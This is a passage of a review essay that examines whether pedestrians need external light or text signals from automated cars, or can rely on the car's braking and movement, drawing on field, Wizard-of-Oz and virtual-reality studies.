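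If pedestrians depended on drivers' signals, observers at crossings should often see drivers signal. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) sent pairs of observers to six places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer watched a pedestrian while the other watched the driver of an approaching vehicle. Of their 989 observations, 701 were interactions, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time.

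No driver sounded a horn, and fewer than 1 percent flashed their lights. In the roughly 475 cases where observers recorded what the driver's hands were doing, about 4 percent of drivers gestured. About 6 percent of pedestrians gestured with their hands, while 89 percent looked towards the approaching vehicle.

A pedestrian who glances towards a vehicle may be looking at its driver. The team had planned to record eye contact but dropped it after a pilot because observers couldn't be sure when it happened. Instead, they questioned 144 of the pedestrians right after they crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Only about a fifth said so in Munich, though just 14 people answered there.

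In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) coded video of busy places where people have to negotiate, and judged explicit communication "rare to non-existent". According to Sripada's summary, 96 percent of the pedestrians and all of the drivers made no explicit gesture. Dey and Terken concluded that eye contact plays no major role.

Even a pedestrian who looks for the driver's eyes may not be able to see them. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues photographed a car at six distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine lighting conditions from glare to night. They showed the photographs online to two groups of 180 people, and asked one group whether there was a driver in the car and the other where the driver was looking.

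People said they couldn't see whether a driver was present in 71 percent of answers to that question, and couldn't see where the driver was looking in 87 percent of answers about gaze. At 15 metres, the figure for gaze was 91 percent. When people thought they could see where the driver was looking, they chose the right one of two possible answers only 60 percent of the time. Before the test, 79 percent believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact, and afterwards 53 percent still did.

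At 20 mph, a car 30 metres away arrives in a little over three seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues consider too short a gap for people to accept. They argue that most pedestrians must therefore have decided whether to cross before they could see the driver. They suspect that people look at a car, see it slow down, and wrongly think their look caused it.

That reasoning fits a pedestrian who is choosing a gap in front of a car that won't stop. It fits less well when the car is slowing for the pedestrian, who may then decide when the car is ten metres away or less. At 5 metres, participants said they could make out the driver's gaze in about 40 percent of answers. A person at the kerb may also see more than a photograph on a home computer shows, especially when the driver moves.

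Studies in slower places found that pedestrians looked at drivers more often. In a car park, they looked at the driver in 65 percent of encounters, according to *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a review of the arguments for and against such interfaces. Drivers usually made a clear choice to stop or carry on when the pedestrian looked at them, and more often slowed without stopping when the pedestrian didn't. Looking may have prompted the decision, but decisive drivers might also attract more looks.

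Onkhar and colleagues tested the effect of eye contact in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022). Participants watched online videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They felt safe more often when the driver made eye contact, and this mattered when the car was slowing or waiting. De Winter and Dodou add that eye contact had no effect while the car was far away, and that nobody wanted to cross in front of a car that was driving off, whatever its driver did. The observers in Leeds, Athens and Munich worked on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication on slower roads and in deadlocks. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, since the vehicle's movement is enough for most crossings on ordinary roads and drivers help in the slow ones where it isn't.

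### A car with no visible driver

Several teams have tested how people react to a car with no visible driver. They used Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person drives a vehicle that participants believe drives itself. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume made to look like an empty car seat. The driver looked out through sheer black fabric and steered with black-gloved hands on the bottom of the wheel. The car, an electric Volkswagen, had a dummy laser scanner on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

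The study covered 67 people on the Stanford campus, mostly at the exit of a car park where pedestrians have the right of way, and at a traffic circle full of cyclists. A coordinator watched for pedestrians and told the driver by radio when to set off, so that the car would reach the crosswalk just as they did. On the first day the driver was cautious. On the second day he approached faster, stopped later, and moved forward briefly after stopping, as the pedestrian was about to cross.

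Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This suggests that ordinary movement was enough and that misleading movement caused the trouble. But the study was a first trial of the method, on a campus where people may expect odd vehicles. AlAdawy and colleagues also point out that it is unclear when people noticed the empty seat. Anyone who noticed it only halfway across had decided to cross without knowing that no driver was visible.

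*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar field study in everyday traffic, using a car with no explicit signals. Some pedestrians were surprised and others didn't notice anything unusual, but all crossed in front of the car. The researchers concluded that the car's motion may be enough for routine encounters. Sripada reports that Moore's team also found no statistically significant difference in the quality of encounters with and without a visible driver.

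The empty driver's seat can affect pedestrians even if they still cross in front of the car. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a hidden-driver study with 130 people in the Netherlands, which confirmed that pedestrians change their behaviour when they meet such a car. A person who hesitates for two seconds and then crosses counts as a success in a study of whether pedestrians cross, but as a change of behaviour in a study like this one.

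### Driving that people can read

Moore and colleagues treat the car's motion as an interface, which engineers can design as deliberately as a lamp. A human driver brakes to stop the car, and this also happens to signal that the car is stopping. Software can choose, from many ways of stopping, the one that people understand soonest.

Stopping short of the crossing is a simple example. A car travelling at 30 km/h, 40 metres from a crossing, has to brake at 0.99 metres per second squared to stop five metres short of it, compared with 0.87 to stop right at it. The passengers would hardly notice the difference, but the pedestrian sees slightly stronger braking and then a gap between the car and the crossing.

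Researchers have also tried less natural movements. A car's front dips when it brakes, and one team exaggerated the dip or made it start before the braking. These changes had little effect on when people crossed, and people disliked them. In the same experiment, people started crossing sooner when the car braked early and hard than when it braked at a constant rate.

Another idea is to signal the car's intention by moving it sideways within its lane. When researchers asked drivers to show pedestrians that they would not stop, the drivers chose to shift about half a metre away from the pedestrians. Sripada tested this kind of signal in an online experiment with 638 participants, after excluding unreliable data. Each watched 28 videos of an approaching car and held down a key while they felt safe to cross. The car signalled that it would yield by shifting towards the pedestrian in some groups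 and away in others. In every group the shift made people more willing to cross in front of a yielding car, so they may have learnt its meaning from the videos. In a later version with 1,104 participants, the effects were rather small and few people understood the movement. Many thought that the car was avoiding them, or that the driver or the hardware had made an error.

So the movements that work best are the ones drivers already make, done earlier and more clearly. Pedestrians have to be taught what an invented movement means, just as they do with a light strip.

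Some commercial robotaxis, including those of Baidu and Pony.ai, already rely on ordinary driving to show pedestrians what they intend. Tran and colleagues found that, as of late 2025, most publicly documented deployments of automated vehicles in China seemed to run without a dedicated external interface. The finding rests on what companies had made public, so it could have missed undocumented signals, and Baidu or Pony.ai could have added one in 2026.

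These services show that robotaxis can operate among pedestrians without a yielding signal. They don't show whether a signal would help, which would require comparing how long people wait and how often they misjudge the car with and without one.

### Gimmick or useful addition

De Winter and Dodou wrote their review after other researchers told them informally that external interfaces might be unnecessary. They present three arguments against interfaces and five in favour, and several of these are counterarguments to others.

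The main argument against replacing the driver's cues is that pedestrians rely mostly on the vehicle's movement, so nothing needs to replace them. The evidence on eye contact at close range challenges this. De Winter and Dodou think losing the driver could cause some uncertainty or confusion but would not be disastrous.

A second objection is that designers still disagree about colours and wording, and about how a car should address one person among several. Two automated cars could give the same pedestrian different cues, and de Winter and Dodou found no study that had considered this. They say these problems may never be solved, in which case it would be best to have no interface. But they also argue, in defence of interfaces, that people misread a car's movement too, and that movement may also need standards and training.

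The last objection is that interfaces can distract or confuse people, or lead them to rely too much on a signal. Most studies took place online, in virtual reality or on quiet test sites, where little competes for attention. When one team put a light strip on a car in a busy city, pedestrians often didn't notice it.

Yet people say they want interfaces, and most of those who had overlooked the light strip told interviewers they liked the idea. In a field study with an automated shuttle, 17 of 30 people called external communication necessary, 8 called it helpful but not necessary, and 5 called it unnecessary. But when asked whether the display had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, 16 said yes and 14 reported no difference. People's desire for an interface is therefore weak evidence that it works.

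Two further arguments for interfaces concern information that movement can't convey. First, an interface can show the software's plan before braking begins. De Winter and Dodou call this possible gain "superhuman performance", since no human driver offers it. This is the hardest point to answer for those who think movement is enough, because braking can't be seen before it starts. Second, an interface can do more than announce a stop. In one virtual-reality study, a car displayed "I SEE YOU" in reply to a pedestrian's gesture, and the pedestrian could stop gesturing sooner.

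The remaining argument against relying on movement is that people already misread it and crash. A European study examined 56 intersection crashes, 20 with pedestrians and 36 with cyclists. In 36 of the 56, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. This is good evidence that movement is not an infallible cue, but a sample of crashes leaves out all the crossings where people read it correctly. Lamps are also not the only possible remedy. De Winter and Dodou suggest two remedies, one of which is for automated cars to detect people reliably and slow down.

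### Where movement runs out

Movement is least informative when a car is already slow. On an open street, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs a reason to slow down, so a person at the kerb can guess that it is slowing for them. A car ten metres away at 8 km/h has a time to collision of 4.5 seconds, close to that of the car in the table at 40 metres, but the driver or software may be giving way, looking for a parking space or waiting for somebody else. Movement is also ambiguous at a corner, since cars slow down to turn whether or not anyone is crossing. Sripada tested whether this confuses people, and found that a turn signal made a significant difference to their willingness to cross in only one of the four groups.

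Shared spaces combine these difficulties and have no marked line for a car to stop short of. The software can try to end a deadlock there by edging the car forward, as human drivers do. But de Winter and Dodou cite a study which found that people are prone to misinterpret this movement, because they can't tell whether a driver has made a mistake or a computer is imitating one.

Once a car has stopped, a pedestrian can no longer tell from its movement what it will do next. Suppose it waits three metres from the crossing and pulls away at 2 metres per second squared just as she steps out. It reaches the crossing in 1.7 seconds, but she needs 2.9 seconds to cross the lane. The car would have to wait about 8.5 metres back for her to get clear in time. Stopping farther back helps, but on most streets a car will wait closer than that, and she has to trust that it will stay. The car in the Stanford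 study caused trouble at this point.

Blind pedestrians can't see these cues and listen to traffic instead, but an electric car makes little engine noise at low speed. Moore's (2019) dissertation, *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*, sets out requirements for an artificial engine sound as well as for socially appropriate stopping. A sound that dropped in pitch as the car slowed could let a blind pedestrian hear the braking. Once the car went quiet, they would still have to work out whether it was waiting for them, as sighted pedestrians do at the end of the approach.

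## Whether added signals change when people cross

If seeing a car slow down is enough for people to decide to cross, a light on the car should make little difference. Otherwise, they should set off sooner when the light is on. Izquierdo and colleagues tested this on a university campus near Madrid, with a self-driving car and pedestrians who actually walked in front of it. They found no earlier field study that had both.

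### A real automated car at a crossing

Thirty-two people completed the experiment, 18 men and 14 women with an average age of about 40. The team recruited university staff, friends, relatives and others. They took part in pairs. One person rode in the car while the other crossed, and then they swapped.

The car approached the crossing on a single-lane road at 30 km/h. In early-braking runs it began to slow 40 metres before its stopping point, decelerated at 0.87 m/s², and took 9.6 seconds to stop. In late-braking runs it began at 20 metres, decelerated at 1.74 m/s², and took 4.8 seconds. The researchers call the late braking aggressive, but firm braking slows a car more than three times as quickly.

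An LED strip on the front bumper glowed red while the car cruised and turned green the moment it began to brake, so it gave no advance notice of the braking.

Each pedestrian stood with their back to the road. When the car reached a set point, a member of staff asked them to turn round and walk to the crossing. In the first run the car drove through without stopping, so that pedestrians would think it might drive through again. The next four runs, in random order, combined early or late braking with the light on or off, and the car stopped in all of them. A backup driver sat at the wheel, hidden by the sun visor, and did not intervene.

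Nobody can see the moment when a person decides to cross, so the team used the video frame in which the person entered the car's lane. For that frame, they calculated the car's distance, speed, time to collision and apparent size to the pedestrian. After each run, the pedestrian rated their confidence that the car would stop, from 1 (none) to 7 (total). The table gives averages calculated from the answers in the study's 2023 preprint.

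| Run | Average confidence | People who answered 6 or 7 | Where the car was when they stepped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking, light on | 6.2 | 26 of 32 | Farthest away |
| Early braking, light off | 5.3 | 15 of 32 | Nearer |
| Late braking, light on | 5.3 | 17 of 32 | Nearest |
| Late braking, light off | 4.7 | 10 of 32 | Nearest, with no detectable difference from the run above |

When the car braked early, people said they were more confident with the light, and they stepped out while the car was farther away, as the light's supporters predict. When it braked late, people again said they were more confident with the light, but they did not step out any earlier.

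The two middle rows show that questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. People were about equally confident in a car that braked early without a light and one that braked late with a light, yet they stepped out at a greater distance from the early-braking car. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive in a car's movement affects their decision more than the light does.

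Another possible reason the light did not help with late braking is that it changed too late. The strip stayed red until the car was 20 metres away, or 2.4 seconds from the crossing at its current speed. Participants knew that red meant cruising, so they had reason to wait until then. Once the strip turned green, they had little time left to cross any earlier.

With late braking, the time to collision when people stepped out was also shorter with the light than without it, and the car's image was growing faster. The light may have led people to accept a smaller safety margin, but these differences could also be due to chance. The team made 60 such comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, so about three false positives could be expected. The car's distance and speed did not differ detectably between the two late-braking runs.

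The results differed for passengers, who only answered questions. A dashboard screen that announced "pedestrian detected" raised their confidence when the car braked late, but made no detectable difference when it braked early.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers told participants beforehand that red meant the car was cruising and green meant it had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly. They did not say that green meant stopping, but the explanation removed much of the ambiguity of a green light on a car. The result therefore applies to people who had learnt the code a few minutes earlier.

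Participants crossed one at a time in front of a single car and walked only as far as a central island, so nothing else competed for their attention. Even so, two of the 32 reported seeing no light in the early-braking run that had one. One participant said the light had "somewhat" improved their confidence in a run that had no light.

The car also yielded every time after the first run. After two or three runs, a participant could correctly conclude that it would always stop, and step out early whatever the light showed. The random order spread this learning evenly over the four conditions, so the learning doesn't explain the differences between them, but it probably made people bolder than they would be in the street. After the experiment, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about dealing with an automated vehicle on foot, and one was less confident.

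The preprint reports which differences were statistically significant, but not their size in metres. This matters for the argument about lights because a gain of half a metre and a gain of ten metres would both count as success.

### Trials with a hidden driver

Several other teams used Wizard of Oz cars. In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) tested a light strip with different ways of braking. Participants indicated their willingness to cross but never walked in front of the car. The strip helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough that people were unsure it would stop. When the strip's message contradicted the car's movement, people relied on the movement.

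This fits what happened near Madrid. The early-braking car had slowed to about 21 km/h when it was 20 metres away, which left pedestrians time to use a light to resolve any doubt. The late-braking car was still travelling at 30 km/h at that distance.

Loew, Graefe and colleagues (2022), in *Go Ahead, Please!*, measured how many seconds a light signal saves. They drove a car on a road on the Technical University of Munich's premises, with other traffic, and hid the driver and a colleague under seat covers. They gave their 30 participants, mostly students, a cover story about testing GPS accuracy and did not explain the lights. Each participant walked a set route and met the car 12 times, three times with each of three light signals and three times with none.

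One signal was a cyan band round the car that pulsed slowly to mean "I'm letting you go ahead". Another lit only the part of the band nearest the pedestrian, to mean "I saw you". The third combined the pulsing band with a lamp aimed at the pedestrian. The light came on, and braking was due to start, when the car's front wheel reached a line seven metres away. The team timed how long each person took from then to start walking.

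| Signal | Average time before the person set off | Difference from no signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | |
| Light that follows the pedestrian | 1.71 s | 0.59 s, not statistically significant |
| Pulsing band and lamp | 1.54 s | 0.76 s |
| Pulsing band | 1.41 s | 0.89 s |

The choice of signal accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in these times after setting aside differences between individuals, which statisticians call a large effect. The pulsing band saved 0.89 seconds, or about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much the times vary). The sample was smaller than 30. The data from one of the two meeting points were unusable, one participant ignored the traffic altogether, and the main test appears to rest on 23 people.

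Loew and colleagues report that the car was travelling at 20 km/h, started braking seven metres from the person and stopped four metres away. Stopping from that speed in three metres takes braking of about 5 metres per second squared, more than one would expect from the regenerative braking they describe, so the car had probably slowed down already. If it braked at a gentle 1.6 metres per second squared over those three metres, it took about 1.9 seconds to stop. This suggests that the average person set off at about the time the car stopped when it showed the pulsing band, but only after it had stopped when it had no light.

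A light that comes on with the brakes may therefore mostly shorten the wait in front of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped. But Loew and colleagues acknowledge that participants could also learn from experience, because the car stopped for them every time. In interviews, 16 of 29 people mentioned the braking as a reason they felt informed about what the car would do, and 11 mentioned the lights.

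Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, focused on how safe people felt. They hid the real steering wheel of a right-hand-drive Volvo and put a dummy one on the left, where a second person sat as the apparent driver and read a newspaper to suggest that the car was driving itself. A strip of white and yellow lights at the top of the windscreen widened from the middle when the car was about to yield and shrank again when it was about to set off.

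In the first of two experiments, nine people stood at a kerb and said whether they would cross before the car had fully stopped. This test did give advance notice. The yielding signal came on when the car was 45 metres away, about 7.5 seconds before the car, travelling at about 12 km/h, began to brake at 20 metres. Three of the nine said they would cross before it stopped, compared with one of nine without the lights. A difference of two people could easily be chance, but the result also suggests that most people will not act on a light alone, even with long notice and after an explanation.

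In the second experiment, 24 people walked from behind a wall to a parking meter in a garage and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When a car was approaching, the median rating was 5 if the person at the wheel seemed to be driving, 3 if that person was reading, and 5 if that person was reading and the lights were on. When the car was stationary, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. When the car passed before the person reached the road, the lights made no detectable difference.

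The lights restored the sense of safety people felt with an attentive driver. But the comparison favours the lights, because the driver in the car without them seemed to be reading a newspaper. This could alarm people more than an empty seat or a passenger in the back would. One participant said of the car that "it was slowing nicely but still it did not feel convincing". The study doesn't show how much of that unease came from the automation and how much from the newspaper.

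### A display that decides when to appear

A display that follows a fixed rule, such as switching on at 25 metres, sometimes shows a message to someone who already understands what the car will do. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a display that appears only when the car's plan and the pedestrian's seem to conflict over who goes first.

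The software estimates how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths cross. The team trained it on 275 encounters filmed by drones at German junctions, so that it could judge from those times whether each side was inclined to go first or to wait. It then turns the two judgements into numbers between 0 and 1, *s*ᵥ for the vehicle and *s*ₚ for the pedestrian, and combines them into a cooperation score:

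score = *s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The display comes on whenever the score is below 0.9, showing "WALK" if the car is yielding and "DON'T WALK" if it isn't. If one number is 0.95 and the other 0.05, the score is 0.905, and the display stays off because the two sides agree on an order. If both are 0.5, the score is 0.5, and the display comes on.

Thirty-two people took part in a virtual reality experiment at Tongji University in Shanghai. They wore a headset, moved with a handheld controller, and were told to cross as quickly as possible without a collision. In one scene, the automated car approached at 7 metres per second (25 km/h), started braking 15 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short, while a human-driven car came the other way. The team measured the time from a person's first look at the automated car until they started to cross without stopping again.

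| Display | Time before crossing | Felt safety, out of 10 | Attention to surroundings, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.90 s | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| "WALK" from 25 metres | 5.44 s | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| "WALK" when the software detected disagreement | 4.79 s | 7.7 | 7.0 |

The car stopped about six seconds into the scene, and without a display people typically waited until then to cross. With the display that came on at 25 metres, 1.4 seconds before the car began braking, they crossed 1.5 seconds earlier (about 0.6 standard deviations). With the adaptive display, they crossed 2.1 seconds earlier (about one standard deviation).

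The evidence that the adaptive display beat the fixed one on this measure is weak. The gap between them is 0.65 seconds, and the reported averages and spreads give a t-value of about 1.2, well below the roughly 2 needed for statistical significance. In this scene the adaptive display came on in every run, so the two displays differed only in when they appeared.

### Why virtual reality favours signals

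The table below compares the trials. The light or display helped in all of them, but the measured gain was largest in virtual reality, where people did not physically walk or risk anything.

| Trial | Method | People | What people did | Effect of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izquierdo and colleagues | Car driving itself | 32 | Crossed | Car farther away when they stepped out, with early braking only |
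| Loew and colleagues | Hidden driver | 30 | Crossed | Set off up to 0.9 s sooner |
| Habibovic and colleagues, street | Hidden driver | 9 | Said whether they would cross | 3 willing before a full stop, against 1 |
| Habibovic and colleagues, garage | Hidden driver | 24 | Crossed, then rated their safety | Median rating of 5, against 3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Virtual reality | 32 | Crossed with a controller | Set off 1.5 to 2.1 s sooner |

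These trials differ in too many ways for the table to prove that virtual reality inflates the result. A better comparison comes from interACT, a European project whose partners tested one family of lights in several places. According to Loew and colleagues, people in a pedestrian simulator in Leeds set off sooner with the lights than without them. In a BMW simulator, the pulsing band made people set off sooner only if they had already learnt what it meant. On a test track in Munich, the different signals made no detectable difference to when people crossed, and results from a track in Turin suggested that the lights might not affect the decision at all. The Munich campus road, where the pulsing band saved 0.9 seconds, is an exception.

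Virtual reality probably makes signals seem more effective than they would be on a real road. A mistaken step can't injure participants, so they risk little by trusting a display. Headsets also show less detail than the eye can resolve, which may make slight braking harder to notice, while designers can make the display as large and bright as they like, without sun or dirt. Participants often go through many near-identical runs in which the display is the most obvious change, so they may guess what the experimenters are studying. Sun and colleagues' instruction to cross as quickly as possible adds to the bias, because few pedestrians are in such a hurry.

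*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) defines the behavioural gap as the difference between how people behave in a virtual scene and in the equivalent real one. Virtual results apply to real streets only where this gap is small. One way to measure it is to have the same people cross a real road and an exact virtual copy of it, and Izquierdo and colleagues proposed repeating their own experiment in virtual reality to do this.

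A Wizard of Oz trial uses a real car on a real road, but a hidden person drives it, so it tests human driving. That driver may brake a little differently each time and may be more considerate of pedestrians than software would be. In Loew and colleagues' study, a team member switched the lights on by hand with a tablet, so the timing varied too. Hiding the driver also restricts the experiment. Habibovic and colleagues had to keep people from looking into the car as it passed, in case they spotted the real driver.

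A self-driving car can repeat the same manoeuvre for every participant, but the researchers must find a quiet road, keep a backup driver on board and make sure the car always stops. Virtual reality is the only one of these methods that safely lets people step out in front of a car that isn't going to stop.

Much of the research covers simple scenes, such as a single pedestrian and a single approaching vehicle, as Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey (2024) note in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users*. Most trials share this weakness, whatever their method.

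### Feeling safe, setting off sooner and crossing safely

Greater confidence, earlier crossing and safer crossing can each occur without the others, although researchers often treat them as signs of the same improvement.

Near Madrid, people felt more confident with late braking and the light, but did not cross sooner. Habibovic and colleagues increased people's sense of safety, but warned that their results can't show whether people were actually safer. They cite research that suggests calm people make better decisions. That may be true, but people can also feel calm when a car is about to hit them.

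Crossing earlier saves pedestrians time, but whether it is safe depends on what the car does next. Izquierdo and colleagues describe a run in which a pedestrian entered the lane when the car was eight metres away and travelling at 17 km/h. Without further braking, the car would have arrived in 1.7 seconds, before the pedestrian could cross the lane. The pedestrian was relying on the car to keep braking, which it did.

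In a trial where the car always stops, participants can't make the mistake of stepping out in front of a car that won't. Someone who stepped out whenever a car showed a green light would get the best score. To measure safety, researchers need to include runs in which the car doesn't yield and count how often people step out anyway.

Sun and colleagues included such runs, in which an automated car drove past at a constant 7 metres per second. Without a display, people began to hold back 3.0 seconds after first looking at the car. The delay was also 3.0 seconds with "DON'T WALK" shown from 25 metres, and 2.2 seconds with the adaptive version. The team also calculated how far apart in time the pedestrian and each car would reach the same point if both carried on as they were.

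For the human-driven car in the other lane, this gap was generally smaller with the fixed display than with no display. It averaged 2.9 seconds with the fixed display and 3.3 seconds with the adaptive one. People also reported paying less attention to their surroundings with the fixed display. In this scene, a message on one car seems to have reduced pedestrians' margin in front of another car. They still felt safer with the fixed display, with an average rating of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.8 with no display.

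### Pedestrians around robotaxis in service

Robotaxis carry passengers on ordinary streets every day, and data on how pedestrians behave around them would be better evidence than any of these trials. Little of that data is public, and Tran and colleagues' review includes few studies of vehicles in service.

Of the studies Izquierdo and colleagues cite, a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues is the closest to a field record. Brown and colleagues analysed publicly available videos of automated vehicles in traffic and documented cases in which pedestrians and vehicles failed to understand each other, including some in which passengers apologised for what the car had done. The videos show that misunderstandings happen but not how often, because people rarely post a video of a car that stopped normally while somebody crossed.

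Researchers could get better figures by placing pairs of observers at crossings, as Lee and colleagues did. In a city where Waymo's taxis, which can show that they are yielding, share streets with robotaxis that can't, observers could time how long people wait before crossing in front of each kind. But the companies' vehicles also look and brake differently, so a shorter wait for Waymo's taxis would not show that the signal was the cause.

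### A trial that could settle the question

The cleanest test would use one company's cars, all driving exactly as they do now, and add a light to some of them that comes on whenever the software has committed to stopping for a pedestrian. Nobody would tell the pedestrians about the light. The cars' sensors could record when each person stepped out, how far away the car was, and how close any other vehicle came.

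A trial would separate the arguments by comparing cars with no signal, cars whose signal comes on with the brakes, and cars whose signal comes on a second or two earlier. Trials with real cars have hardly tested the early signal. The new trial would also need to include traffic queues. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (2024) examines whether people can tell a car that is yielding to them from one that is slowing for traffic farther ahead. People often can't be sure of this on a busy street, and a signal that stayed off when the car was slowing for traffic might help.

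The company shouldn't switch the light signal on and off at random from one crossing to the next. Once local people had learnt the signal, they would take its absence as a sign that the car wouldn't stop, and would wait longer for unlit cars than they do today. The light would then appear to save time only because waits for unlit cars had grown. Assigning whole districts to one version for several months avoids this and shows whether people's behaviour changes as the novelty wears off. Districts differ, though, so the trial would need many of them and a period of measurement before the lights came on.

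A study would not need many crossings to show whether people set off sooner with the signal. About 210 crossings with it and 210 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 seconds, a third of what Loew and colleagues measured, if times varied as much as theirs did and the crossings were independent. Because people in the same district behave alike, the number needed would be several times higher, but a university team could still manage it with a company's cooperation.

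Measuring whether people cross safely is much harder because dangerous moments are rare. If one crossing in 1,000 ended in a close call and the signal raised this to 1.5 in 1,000, researchers would need about 78,000 crossings with the signal and as many without it to have the same chance of detecting the increase. No laboratory or observer at a kerb can collect that many. A company with a large fleet could, but it would have to let outsiders see the data to persuade anyone who doubts its signal.

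## Whether signals stay safe in crowds, after faults and for people who cannot read them

In most of the trials that found a benefit, one pedestrian faced one car that was going to stop. On a busier street, a light that saves her a second in front of that car could also lead her to step into the path of another. The light could be wrong, and some pedestrians can't see it or don't know what it means.

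### One car stops and the next one doesn't

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. An automated car in the near lane stops for her and displays "I am stopping". Walking at 1.2 metres a second, she enters the far lane after 2.9 seconds and leaves it after 5.8. Unless its driver or software brakes, a car in the far lane travelling at 50 km/h will reach her path while she is in that lane if it was between 41 and 81 metres away when she set off.

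The message on the first car was true, and it was allocentric (it described what the car was doing), as reviewers recommend. But "this car is stopping" does not mean "it is safe to cross", so the pedestrian still has to check the far lane herself. On a single-lane road the two statements mean nearly the same thing, so someone who has learnt the signal there could easily skip the check.

A stopped vehicle can also hide another in the next lane, and a lamp on the stopped vehicle does not improve the pedestrian's view. Suppose both lanes run the same way, and a tall van 1.8 metres wide waits in the middle of the lane nearest the kerb, three metres short of the crossing. When the pedestrian is two metres from the kerb, still in front of the van, she can see a car in the next lane only if it is within about 11 metres. The cars that would hit her if she walked on are 27 to 48 metres away. If the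 van had stopped ten metres short of the crossing, she could see 36 metres up the next lane, enough to spot the nearest of those cars.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) put 45 people on a virtual four-lane street, using a headset that tracked their eyes. The automated cars showed no message, a description ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). People mostly made mistakes when a car in a lane they were not yet dealing with signalled that it was yielding. In those cases, instructions misled them more often than descriptions did.

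Descriptions also had drawbacks. People looked at them for longer, spread their gaze more widely over cars in the other lane, and had a higher mental load. The allocentric wording therefore seems safer on a wide street but takes more attention. The participants were aged 20 to 28, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport, so the general public might make more mistakes.

### Cars that coordinate what they show

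A car in the near lane could use V2V messages to help check that both lanes are safe before inviting a pedestrian to cross. An awareness message from the car in the far lane would show that it was slowing, and a manoeuvre coordination message would show that it planned to stop. This way, pedestrians without connected devices would get some benefit from V2X, because the cars receive the messages. The near car would still need its own sensors to track cars without radios, and a valid signature on a message would not guarantee that the sender stops.

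Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their 32 participants wore a headset and walked across a virtual street with one lane in each direction. Each crossed nine times, three times with no display, three with separate displays and three with linked ones. An automated car in the near lane always yielded. In the far lane, an automated car yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no car yielded.

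With separate displays, the stopped car projected a green crosswalk onto its own half of the road, regardless of what was happening in the other half. With linked displays, one car projected a red crosswalk while the far lane was dangerous and turned it green once both lanes were safe.

| Display | Runs that ended in a collision in the far lane | Average time before setting off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 96 | 12.8 s |
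| Separate | 10 of 96 | 10.5 s |
| Linked | 12 of 96 | 12.2 s |

The differences in collisions could easily be due to chance. To detect a real rise from 7 to 12 collisions in 96 runs, the team would have needed roughly 500 runs with each display. The team also left out the cars' emergency braking so that any collision would reflect the displays, and this made collisions far more common than they would be on a street.

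In interviews, participants blamed 13 of the 29 collisions on misjudging distance or time, partly because of the headset, and 10 on assuming that vehicles would stop or slow for them. They blamed only three on misreading a display, all involving the separate green crosswalk. One person "saw the green" and walked across the whole street. Linking the displays removed this mistake, but people still assumed too much about the cars.

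People felt safer with either kind of display than with none. With separate displays they also set off 2.3 seconds sooner than with no display, the only clear difference in timing. Linked displays saved them no detectable time, but this could count as a success, since the aim was to make people look before stepping out.

The colour red caused the most trouble. The team chose it because Australian roads use red paint to alert drivers, such as near schools, and meant the red crosswalk to signal that people could cross but should take care. Some participants refused to cross, while others saw a crosswalk and a stopped car and crossed without thinking about the colour. Explaining the design in advance helped only partly. Of the 16 people who received an explanation, 10 took red as a reminder to be vigilant, but 8 still reported confusion or hesitation.

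The team had also added an animated Wi-Fi symbol to show that the cars were connected. Of the 16 people who were given no explanation, 11 were unsure what it meant, and five took its spreading waves as an invitation to cross.

In one scene the linked display stayed red even when the gaps in the far lane were long enough to cross, as it might if the radio connection were weak. This cautious default is sensible, but people who keep seeing red on an empty road will learn to ignore the display.

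Some participants who knew that the cars were linked thought that if one had stopped for a pedestrian, the other should have stopped as well. Coordinating the cars in this way seems a better use of the radio link. A car could alert the others to the person in front of it and make them slow down, and the pedestrian would not have to read anything.

### One signal for several people

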